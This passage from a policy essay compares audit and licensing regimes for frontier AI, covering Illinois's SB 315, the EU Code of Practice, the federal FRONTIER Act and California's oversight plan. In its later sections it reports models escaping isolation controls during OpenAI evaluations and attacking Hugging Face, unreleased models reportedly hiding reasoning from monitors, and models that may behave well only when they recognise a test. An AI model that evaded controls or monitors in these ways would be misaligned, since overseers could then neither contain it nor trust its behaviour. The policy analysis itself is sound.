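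Supporters can reply that refusing an audit would raise doubts about a developer's safety. If eight of ten leading developers had a respected audit, insurers might charge the other two more, and customers might go elsewhere. This could persuade a developer that cares about cautious customers to get an audit, but it would have little effect on one that gives its models away or sells mainly to people who want fewer safeguards.

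The state could offer a larger reward, but that would also make a lenient audit more valuable. A company that could escape most lawsuits with a certificate would have a strong reason to look for the easiest assessor. The first version of SB 813 created this risk. The signed law may offer too little to attract companies that were not already willing to be audited. A large reward could work if the state supervised assessors closely, but the annual reports give it little information for doing so.

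Optional audits may be easier to defend as preparation for a requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a robust framework for deciding who may conduct them, what standards apply, and how to hold auditors accountable. In 2024, Anthropic argued for building a prototype testing regime to learn what works. Assessors could practise with willing developers, and the state could find out which assessors are good. Assessors would get less practice with developers that hide things, since those developers are the least likely to volunteer.

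Even an optional scheme could lock in untested methods, because courts and customers may come to expect whatever the state has approved. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, written about the bill's first version, warned lawmakers against setting expectations too early about what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

California may require outside oversight before it can see how optional audits work. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported in late November that Newsom wants legislators to pass a package before he leaves office, and that the package includes mandatory outside oversight. If they do, the requirement will become law before the state has designated its first IVO.

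## The case for a legal duty to be audited

A careless developer can decline a voluntary audit. Supporters of an audit duty would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor at regular intervals and publish the findings, but would leave developers free to launch. A company that broke its safety promises would then face penalties, bad publicity and questions from customers. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to pass such a law for frontier AI, and a bill in Congress would go further.

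### Why require an audit but not permission

The basic argument is that a company's word about its own safety is weak evidence. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, runs the tests, judges the results and announces that it followed the framework. Developers sometimes report bad news. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, told Illinois lawmakers that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). But outsiders can't tell what other bad news a company has kept to itself, or whether its staff put the promised safeguards in place.

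Company accounts are a precedent for a legal duty to be audited. US law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. An auditor's criticism does not by itself stop a company from trading, but investors can read the report and decide what to do. Publicity would probably work less well for frontier AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to the company. An AI audit duty therefore depends more on the state acting on what auditors find.

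A uniform duty also helps developers that would welcome an audit but fear being the only ones to submit. Suppose one company volunteers for an audit and publishes a report listing six occasions when staff skipped a required test, while its rival publishes nothing. The first company may well be safer, but it has spent money and staff time on a report that makes it look worse. If both had to publish, readers might learn that the rival's staff had skipped required tests twenty times.

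A law that requires audits but doesn't make release depend on approval limits the damage that a bad auditor can do. A mistaken auditor can embarrass a safe developer but can't keep its model off the market, and no official has to decide whether each new model is safe enough. This is an advantage while assessment methods are immature.

However, the findings may come late. If a developer skips a test and releases the model in February, and its auditor reports the following January, people will have used the model for eleven months before anyone learns about the skipped test. Wisor told lawmakers that model capabilities double every four months. If that is roughly right, they double three times between yearly audits.

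### Audits that legislators proposed and lost

California was the first to try to make audits a legal duty. SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on frontier models, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, which included taking reasonable care to prevent a model from causing critical harm. To do this, the auditor would almost certainly have had to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

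The July 2025 draft of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, delayed yearly audits until 2030 and limited them to checking whether a developer had followed its own protocol. Legislators dropped even this limited requirement before the bill passed. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers, included a yearly independent audit, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither the New York law nor SB 53 requires one.

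The audits were not the deciding reason for Newsom's veto. The audit seems to have been a requirement that the sponsors of SB 53 and RAISE could drop to save the rest of each bill.

Illinois made an early attempt in February 2025, when Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). The bill would have required a "reputable third-party auditor" to report each year on whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. Didech later became the House sponsor of SB 315, the bill that succeeded. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

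### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted SB 315 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's definitions and thresholds closely follow the California and New York laws, and the audit requirement is its most notable addition.

The audit duty covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, objected that audits would be an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers, and that $500 million would look small as the industry grew. For now, the threshold should exempt nearly all startups. It also exempts a lab that raises billions from investors and trains a frontier model before it earns much revenue. That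 exemption is harder to justify, since a model's dangers do not depend on its developer's revenue.

Developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Lawmakers delayed the start from 2027. They also added rules on who may audit after the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor.

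The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

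The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them real authority.

The auditor gets all materials it reasonably needs for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The law does not expressly mention staff interviews or direct tests of a model, so an auditor that wants either may have to argue for it.

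Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, and must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so they could have trouble telling whether a redacted paragraph describes a dangerous method or an embarrassing failure.

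The Act makes registration a condition for operating. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid a fee. A developer that skips its audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation but does not lose the right to run its models.

### The limits of OpenAI's support

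OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and Anthropic suggested some of the amendments. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for federal law. In Illinois, Schweikert reported, the company stressed the need for a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes OpenAI's strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states adopt nearly identical laws until the laws amount to a national standard.

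Kudon criticised the audit because it was the part of the bill that departed from the shared model. OpenAI's testimony is therefore better evidence that it wants one set of rules than that it wants audits for their own sake, although its federal blueprint also backs third-party audits. It is also easier for a developer to support an audit of its own promises than to let an outsider decide whether those promises are good enough.

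### Passing an audit of a weak framework

An audit can test adherence, meaning whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework, or adequacy, meaning whether keeping them would hold the risk to an acceptable level. Illinois requires a test of adherence. Each developer must describe in its framework how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deploying a model, and the auditor can check that the review took place. But the auditor does not have to report whether the developer reached the right conclusion.

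Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in more than 1% of trials, while another promises only to "take such results into account". The first developer's model gives useful help in 2% of trials, and the company releases it anyway after some debate. Its auditor must report a deviation. The second developer's model gives useful help in 40% of trials, but the company passes its audit because it held a meeting about the results before releasing the model. The audits make the more careful company look worse, and its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording for next year's framework.

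Developers can also change their promises. In Illinois, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company short of time could cut a promised six-week test to two weeks, explain why, and still comply.

Supporters can reply that outsiders most need help checking adherence. Anyone can read a published framework and criticise its weak points, but only someone with access to the company can find out whether staff follow it. The list of ten required topics rules out a nearly empty framework, and the rule on changes means that a company that weakens its promises must do so publicly. The ban on misleading statements may also help, because if a developer describes weak safeguards as robust, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section could report that as a violation.

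This reply is a persuasive defence of adherence audits, but it doesn't solve the problem. A developer can be honest about a weak framework, and public criticism may not make it write a better one. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called SB 315 a positive development but a low baseline. He worried that its modest standards could become the long-term norm instead of leading to stronger ones. From 2029, the state agency must issue a yearly report recommending any updates to the law it thinks necessary, which gives legislators an occasion to strengthen it.

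### Outside testing under the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for serious harm on a large scale, and to reduce the risks. Following the Code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

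Signatories to the Code agree to assess at least once a year whether they are following their framework and whether it is adequate. Each developer makes this assessment itself and sends it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Office can therefore challenge a weak framework, but its review starts from the developer's own account.

A signatory to the Code commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It may go without outside testers in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been assessed. The second is when the developer searched early enough and still could not find a qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business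 days as an example of a suitable search.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Good testers are scarce, and a slightly smaller version of a familiar model may not be worth much of their time. However, the developer initially judges whether two models are similar, and a developer that dislikes outside testing has little reason to search hard for a tester.

The Code's outside testers evaluate the model, while Illinois auditors check the company's conduct, but neither group has to judge whether the framework as a whole is good enough.

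### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have outsiders make that judgement at the largest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It combines an adherence audit much like Illinois's with an assessment of adequacy. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended this tiered approach by arguing that AI developers should not all face the same rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

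| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years |
| What the assessor examines | Whether the developer has followed its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough |
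| Who does it | An independent auditor with relevant expertise | An independent verification organization (IVO) with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

A developer in the larger category would need both. The bill also gives both kinds of assessor wider access than Illinois does, covering personnel and systems as well as documents. Officials could see the unredacted adequacy report on request.

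The bill would also strengthen the compliance audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. Developers' frameworks would have to meet these requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If they included, say, a specific test for help with biological weapons, a developer could no longer pass the audit by promising to "take results into account".

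Supporters like the adequacy assessment because it evaluates results without fixing the methods in law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing outside bodies to judge frameworks instead of writing detailed technical standards into the statute. Fathom likes that the bill sets one public standard and lets licensed assessors compete to improve their methods. This design is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, and it includes the government-set goal that California removed from SB 813.

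### What counts as acceptable

The goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

An assessor would have trouble applying this definition. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $20 billion, and the worst plausible catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1% the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. The assessor would therefore have to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance of something that has never happened.

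The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were worth $200 billion, the model with a 1% chance of catastrophe would pass. On a literal reading, the test doesn't require cheap precautions. A model with $20 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm would pass without a $1 million safeguard that might cut the expected harm to $5 billion. An assessor could still recommend the safeguard, and the department's regulations could set a stricter minimum.

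During the Illinois debate, TechNet objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Checking whether a company ran a promised test is not very subjective, so the objection was overstated for most of what SB 315 requires, but it is much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment. An adequacy assessment addresses the question people care about, but its answer is much less certain than the fairly reliable answer an adherence audit gives to a narrow question. This is a good reason to require both at the largest developers and to publish the assessor's reasoning so that other experts can challenge it.

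### After an unfavourable assessment

If an IVO found a developer's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether this was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to report to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy. If the IVO later concluded that new information undermined a favourable finding, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days.

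The bill lets a developer operate without a favourable finding. It penalises a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access or file the required reports, but does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation. Unless the department writes rules that make some corrections compulsory, a developer could reject the IVO's recommendations, report this honestly and carry on. An IVO that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A serious but less immediate weakness could go uncorrected for years.

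The adequacy assessment might also take a long time to start. For companies that already qualify, the duty begins a year after the department first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. If no organisation met the requirements for a licence, the largest developers would face only the compliance audit.

### The bill's earlier and later versions

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two sponsors turned the draft's provisions on frontier developers into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was pending in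 September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

The July bill would block states from imposing their own new audit duties on frontier developers, but a revision Trahan outlined on November 19 would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

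The July bill already requires IVOs to consider risks from internal use. An audit focused on AI self-improvement could look more closely at how much the current model does to build the next one, and whether people still check its work. A yearly audit would be too infrequent for this, because a company might train several generations of models between reports.

Trahan had not published the text of her revision by late November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of their caucus, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

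## The case for making outside oversight a condition for operating

Under Illinois's law, a developer can release its next model the same day it receives a damning audit. Supporters of making outside oversight a condition for operating want outsiders involved earlier, and they want the developer's right to proceed to depend on them.

Supporters of mandatory oversight often point to how governments handle other dangerous technologies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. The Pentagon stations staff inside its contractors' factories to oversee weapons as they are built. In AI, according to the proposal, outside researchers typically step in only after something has gone wrong.

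### Why the check would come first

The argument begins with harms that nobody can undo. If someone starts a pandemic with a virus that a model helped to design, punishing the developer can't reverse the deaths. Developers also can't undo some releases, because they can't recall published weights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

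But most harms from AI so far have been less permanent. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was serious, but it ended and Hugging Face could make repairs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it quickly. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to check open-weight releases and the models most likely to contribute to a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to check every advanced model.

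The argument that penalties come too late is strongest when the potential harm is far larger than the company. In most industries, the threat of a penalty makes companies careful before any harm occurs, but owners can't lose more than their company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a precaution would remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The precaution is worth $25 billion to society but at most $2.5 billion to the developer's owners. If it costs $10 billion, they have a financial reason to skip it.

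Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe doesn't expect to be penalised. A developer that has doubts may still release its model because it expects a rival to do so. A condition that binds every leading developer reduces that pressure, since the rival has to wait too.

However, a legislature can punish carelessness before anyone gets hurt, for example by fining a company that skips a test. If the fine is too small to matter, the legislature can raise it. Supporters of a condition must therefore also argue that an outside check would catch dangers the developer would otherwise miss or ignore.

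Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this claim. Let *p* be the chance that a developer is about to release a model that would cause a catastrophe, *d* the chance that the check catches the problem, and *L* the loss if nobody does. Let *C* be the cost of the check and the delay, *f* the chance that the check wrongly blocks a safe model, and *B* the cost of blocking one. The check is worth having if:

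*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and outside assessors catch 30% of dangerous models, requiring an assessment prevents an expected loss of $300 million per model. Suppose the assessment and the delay cost $150 million, and assessors wrongly block 5% of safe models at a cost of $2 billion each, which adds about $100 million. The total cost is then about $250 million, so the requirement is narrowly worthwhile. It would not be if assessors caught only 20% of dangerous models. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the requirement is worthwhile even if assessors catch only 3%.

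These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with any confidence. But they help explain why people who agree that assessment methods are immature still disagree about whether oversight should be a condition for operating. The more likely people think a catastrophe is, the weaker the assessors they will accept. The calculation also leaves out false reassurance. A developer or its customers may take fewer precautions after a favourable assessment, which would make a bad assessment worse than none.

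### Undergoing an assessment and passing one

A law can require a developer either to undergo an assessment before release or to pass it. A table shows most clearly how these requirements differ from an audit duty.

| Rule | Developer skips the assessment | Assessment is inconclusive | Assessment is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit duty | May release, but faces a penalty | May release | May release |
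| Condition to undergo assessment | May not release | May release | May release |
| Condition to pass assessment | May not release | May not release | May not release |

If the condition is only that developers undergo assessment, assessors have to do relatively little. They must examine the model and report what they find, but nobody has to approve or reject the model based on their findings. Officials at least get the information before the release, while they can still use any other powers they have.

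The middle column matters most while testing methods are poor, because many assessments will be inconclusive. An assessor might find no dangerous behaviour but suspect that the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well. A developer that only has to undergo assessment can then go ahead, while one that has to pass must first produce better evidence. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government instead, since it could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

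A strict rule can weaken in practice, though. If the standard demands more certainty than anyone can provide, officials must either block every leading model or accept thin evidence. With billions of dollars depending on each decision, they would be under heavy pressure to accept it. Requiring only that a model be assessed may then be more honest, because it doesn't imply that anyone has shown the model to be safe.

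Both versions also need enough assessors. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, strongly supports mandatory oversight but acknowledges that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. A shortage would delay reports under an audit duty, but it would keep safe models out of use if oversight were a condition for operating. A legislature could let a developer proceed if no assessor is available or if the regulator misses a deadline, but then an understaffed agency would let models through without reviewing them.

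### How California's plan would work

California's Government Operations Agency outlined a mandatory oversight system in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated November 16, 2026, which Governor Newsom released two days later. To make oversight a workable condition for operating, the rules have to settle who is covered, who sets the standard, how assessors test against it, what they can see, who receives their findings, who decides and when to assess again. The report addresses most of these points but does not propose an automatic bar on operating.

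The California Governor's announcement says that all AI companies would have to follow the state's baseline standards. But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, describes duties for major developers of advanced models, and Wiblin describes a plan for large frontier companies. The narrower reading fits the report better, since the report deals only with catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation. The report's coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would later make it easier to test models for other harms.

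The state would write the minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. In the September order that commissioned the report, the State of California had instead asked about verifying companies' frameworks and risk assessments against standards that an independent verification organization had judged adequate. That would have given private assessors a large say in how much risk is acceptable. If the state sets the standards, voters can at least hold someone responsible for that choice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise wants such decisions in Britain to rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

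Licensed assessors would turn the standards into testing procedures. Suppose the state requires that a model give no meaningful help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. An assessor must decide what counts as meaningful help, whom to recruit as test users and how long to let them work with the model. Another assessor might give the users less time and pass a model that the first would fail. Besides licensing assessors, the state would therefore need to compare their methods, and it might even assign assessors to companies.

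Assessors would work with the developer at every stage. UA.News describes "sufficient" access to the models, while Wiblin describes full access to the people and information that assessors need. These two descriptions could mean quite different things in a statute.

The state would receive the findings unredacted, whereas in Illinois the developer can redact the report that officials see. Redactions are a nuisance under an audit duty, but they could make a condition for operating unworkable, because an official can't sensibly clear a model if the developer has blacked out the worst test results.

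A failed assessment alone would apparently not bar a developer from operating. According to Wiblin, the company would have the burden of proving that it complies with the standards, and if it couldn't, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. On this account, the plan falls between requiring developers to undergo an audit and requiring them to pass one in order to operate.

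A court case could take months, and the developer might finish training another model in that time. But the developer would get a hearing before someone independent of both the assessor and the governor, which offers some protection against a mistaken assessor or a vindictive official. Legislators could shorten the process by barring a developer from operating as soon as it fails an assessment and letting it appeal.

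California's plan calls for continuous assessment, but a legislature that wanted a strict condition would have to say which changes or events make an old assessment out of date and require fresh clearance. New tools that let a model act on the internet and serious incidents are strong candidates. Requiring clearance before every update would be a mistake, because developers sometimes need to fix a dangerous weakness the same day. A sensible rule might let developers make urgent safety fixes first and have the assessor review them afterwards.

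### Where the California plan stands

The recommendations have no legal force. No bill had been introduced to enact them in early December, because members could not propose new bills until the Legislature returned on December 7, 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act after he takes office in January. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he says that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

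The plan may take a while to come into effect even if the Legislature supports it. Wiblin explains that an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs two thirds of each house. Democrats hold that many seats but would have few votes to spare if some members found the rules too strict. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

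Developers have not rejected the plan outright. CalMatters quotes Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, as saying he is encouraged that the report moves the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation. But his comment doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting a rule that would let a judge stop its next training run.

### Earlier licensing proposals and China's rules

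Proposals to license AI developers go back to at least 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither proposal. CSIS observes that the strictest state AI bills also won little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

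A proposed California ballot initiative went further than most of these bills. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) describes a new seven-member AI safety commission that would review each large developer's plan for preventing harm, then issue, modify or revoke an annual certification. Its members would need expertise in a relevant field, such as AI safety or corporate governance.

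The initiative treated growth in a model's abilities differently. A developer would notify the commission of a planned "capability expansion", and the commission could delay it only in limited circumstances and within set timelines. This rule puts most of the burden on the commission, which must find a reason to intervene before the deadline. It makes indefinite delay less likely, but a commission short of staff or information might let a dangerous expansion through.

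A smaller scheme would need only four parts: a public safety standard, an independent audit before release, an official with the power to block a model that fails, and incident reporting after release. It could start with the few developers that spend the most on AI. But smaller companies often catch up, so the law would need a way to add a developer whose model became dangerous while its budget was still small.

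China already makes some AI releases conditional on state review. Under its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company samples its training data for illegal content and tests the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

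These tests mainly concern a model's output, including whether it conforms to "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes someone's rights. They are not designed to test whether a model can break into a computer network or escape human control. The company may carry out the assessment itself, so the outside check comes mostly from the authorities. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The Chinese system shows that a government can require clearance for public AI services without stopping companies from launching them. It is poor evidence that such a system would prevent a catastrophe, and it also shows that a state can use the same power to control speech.

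### The voluntary order that worked like a licence

The United States may have had an informal approval system for part of 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government review of frontier models. Developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Mondaq. Classified cybersecurity benchmarks determine which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

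Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued later that month that the order had created a licensing regime anyway. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he cited two events. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. (Ball noted that his views were not OpenAI's.)

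Ball seems right about the effect, but the order probably didn't cause it, at least for Fable. The government restricted that model through its export control directive against non-US citizens. A company that can't check the citizenship of all its users may have to withdraw a model from everyone, which would explain why Ball describes a loss of public access. His evidence on GPT-5.6 is a reported request, which he hedges. Neither event shows that the order contained a hidden licensing power, but together they suggest that a government with enough other leverage over a company can get much the same result without one.

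Ball's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos. Without criteria, a developer can't prepare, or show that officials made a mistake or treated a rival more leniently. The secrecy around the August review framework and the classified benchmarks adds to the problem, because a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. Under state laws based on training compute, a developer can at least check its model's compute against a number.

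Supporters of a statutory condition can cite the episode to argue that officials will block models they fear with or without a legal power to do so, so it is better to make them use published standards, deadlines and appeals. Opponents can cite it to argue that officials with a formal power to approve models would block them out of fear even more often. Ball wants clear and predictable rules but doubted that this administration could write good ones soon, because he knew of nobody in it with frontier AI experience. He also thought a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September.

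He also makes an objection that would apply even to a well-run system. Developers learn how to make models safe partly by watching large numbers of people use them, which they can't reproduce in a laboratory. Ball disagreed with some of the guardrails Anthropic put on Fable, but thought a public release would have let the company improve them quickly. If a rule requires proof of safety before release, and developers can get some of that proof only by releasing the model, the rule could keep useful models off the market for a long time.

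Releasing a model in stages would partly solve this. An assessor could clear it for a thousand users, study what happens, and then clear it for a million. This should work well for finding guardrails that annoy users or miss common kinds of misuse, but poorly for rare catastrophes, since observing a thousand well-behaved testers would reveal little about the one person in ten million who wants to build a weapon. Without testing before release, those dangers would be discovered only afterwards, which is what the condition is meant to avoid.

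Ball also worries that only governments and large companies would get to use the best models. He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if a narrow group that already has wealth and political power controls frontier AI. Making oversight a condition for operating could limit access in this way if models stayed at the first stage of a staged release indefinitely. A law could reduce the danger by requiring the regulator to either widen access by a fixed date or publish its reasons for refusing.

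### Models that never leave the company

A condition that applied only at release would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

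Companies may also use their most capable models internally for a long time. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones, and some show signs of concealing their reasoning from the people who monitor them. These claims come from sources inside the companies, and outsiders can't readily check them, which is itself an argument for giving an assessor access before release.

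So a serious condition would have to start earlier. Before training begins, there is no model to test, so the assessor can only check whether the laboratory could keep thieves from copying the weights, contain an agent that tried to leave the test environment, and stop a training run that went wrong. During training, the assessor can test intermediate versions of the model, known as checkpoints, and afterward the finished model and its safeguards.

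The order of these checks matters because testing can be dangerous too. An assessor testing whether a model can hack a company may need to switch off its safeguards and give it hacking tools, roughly as OpenAI did. A law that required many more such tests without first requiring secure places to run them could cause the kind of incident it was supposed to prevent.

Deciding when internal use needs clearance is also hard, because a model keeps changing during training and staff may start using it informally. The law could require clearance at set amounts of training compute, when a model reaches a new level of ability, or before staff give it a sensitive job such as running experiments on its successor. The job is the best indicator of the danger, but developers and regulators would argue about which jobs count as sensitive.

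Developers have begun to show that outsiders can work inside a laboratory at this stage. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Apollo Research will look for signs that a model might covertly work against its developer. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests. Depending on the project, the assessors can use checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers.

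These agreements weaken the claim that oversight during training is impractical, but they are still voluntary. OpenAI chose the assessors, and the published descriptions include no power for any of them to stop a run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. If oversight were a condition for operating, OpenAI could not lawfully continue without similar assessors.

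The part of California's plan on recursive self-improvement reaches furthest into companies' internal use of AI. Wiblin reports that companies would have to tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could cap this share if the risk became unacceptable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI describes this part as a ban, but the governor's announcement describes a power to set limits. Becerra didn't mention this part when he welcomed the report.

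Such a cap would depend on a workable definition of AI research. If an AI agent rewrites the software that schedules jobs in a data centre, it might be doing routine maintenance or helping to train its successor faster. A company near its limit would call it maintenance, and a regulator with only a quarterly total would probably have to accept that label. An assessor inside the company could look at what the agent did and which projects benefited.

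## Do AI developers keep voluntary commitments?

AI developers keep some of their voluntary safety commitments, but for many others outsiders cannot tell, because most of the evidence comes from the companies. This matters because a legal condition for operating would add little if developers already kept these commitments.

### The 2023 White House commitments

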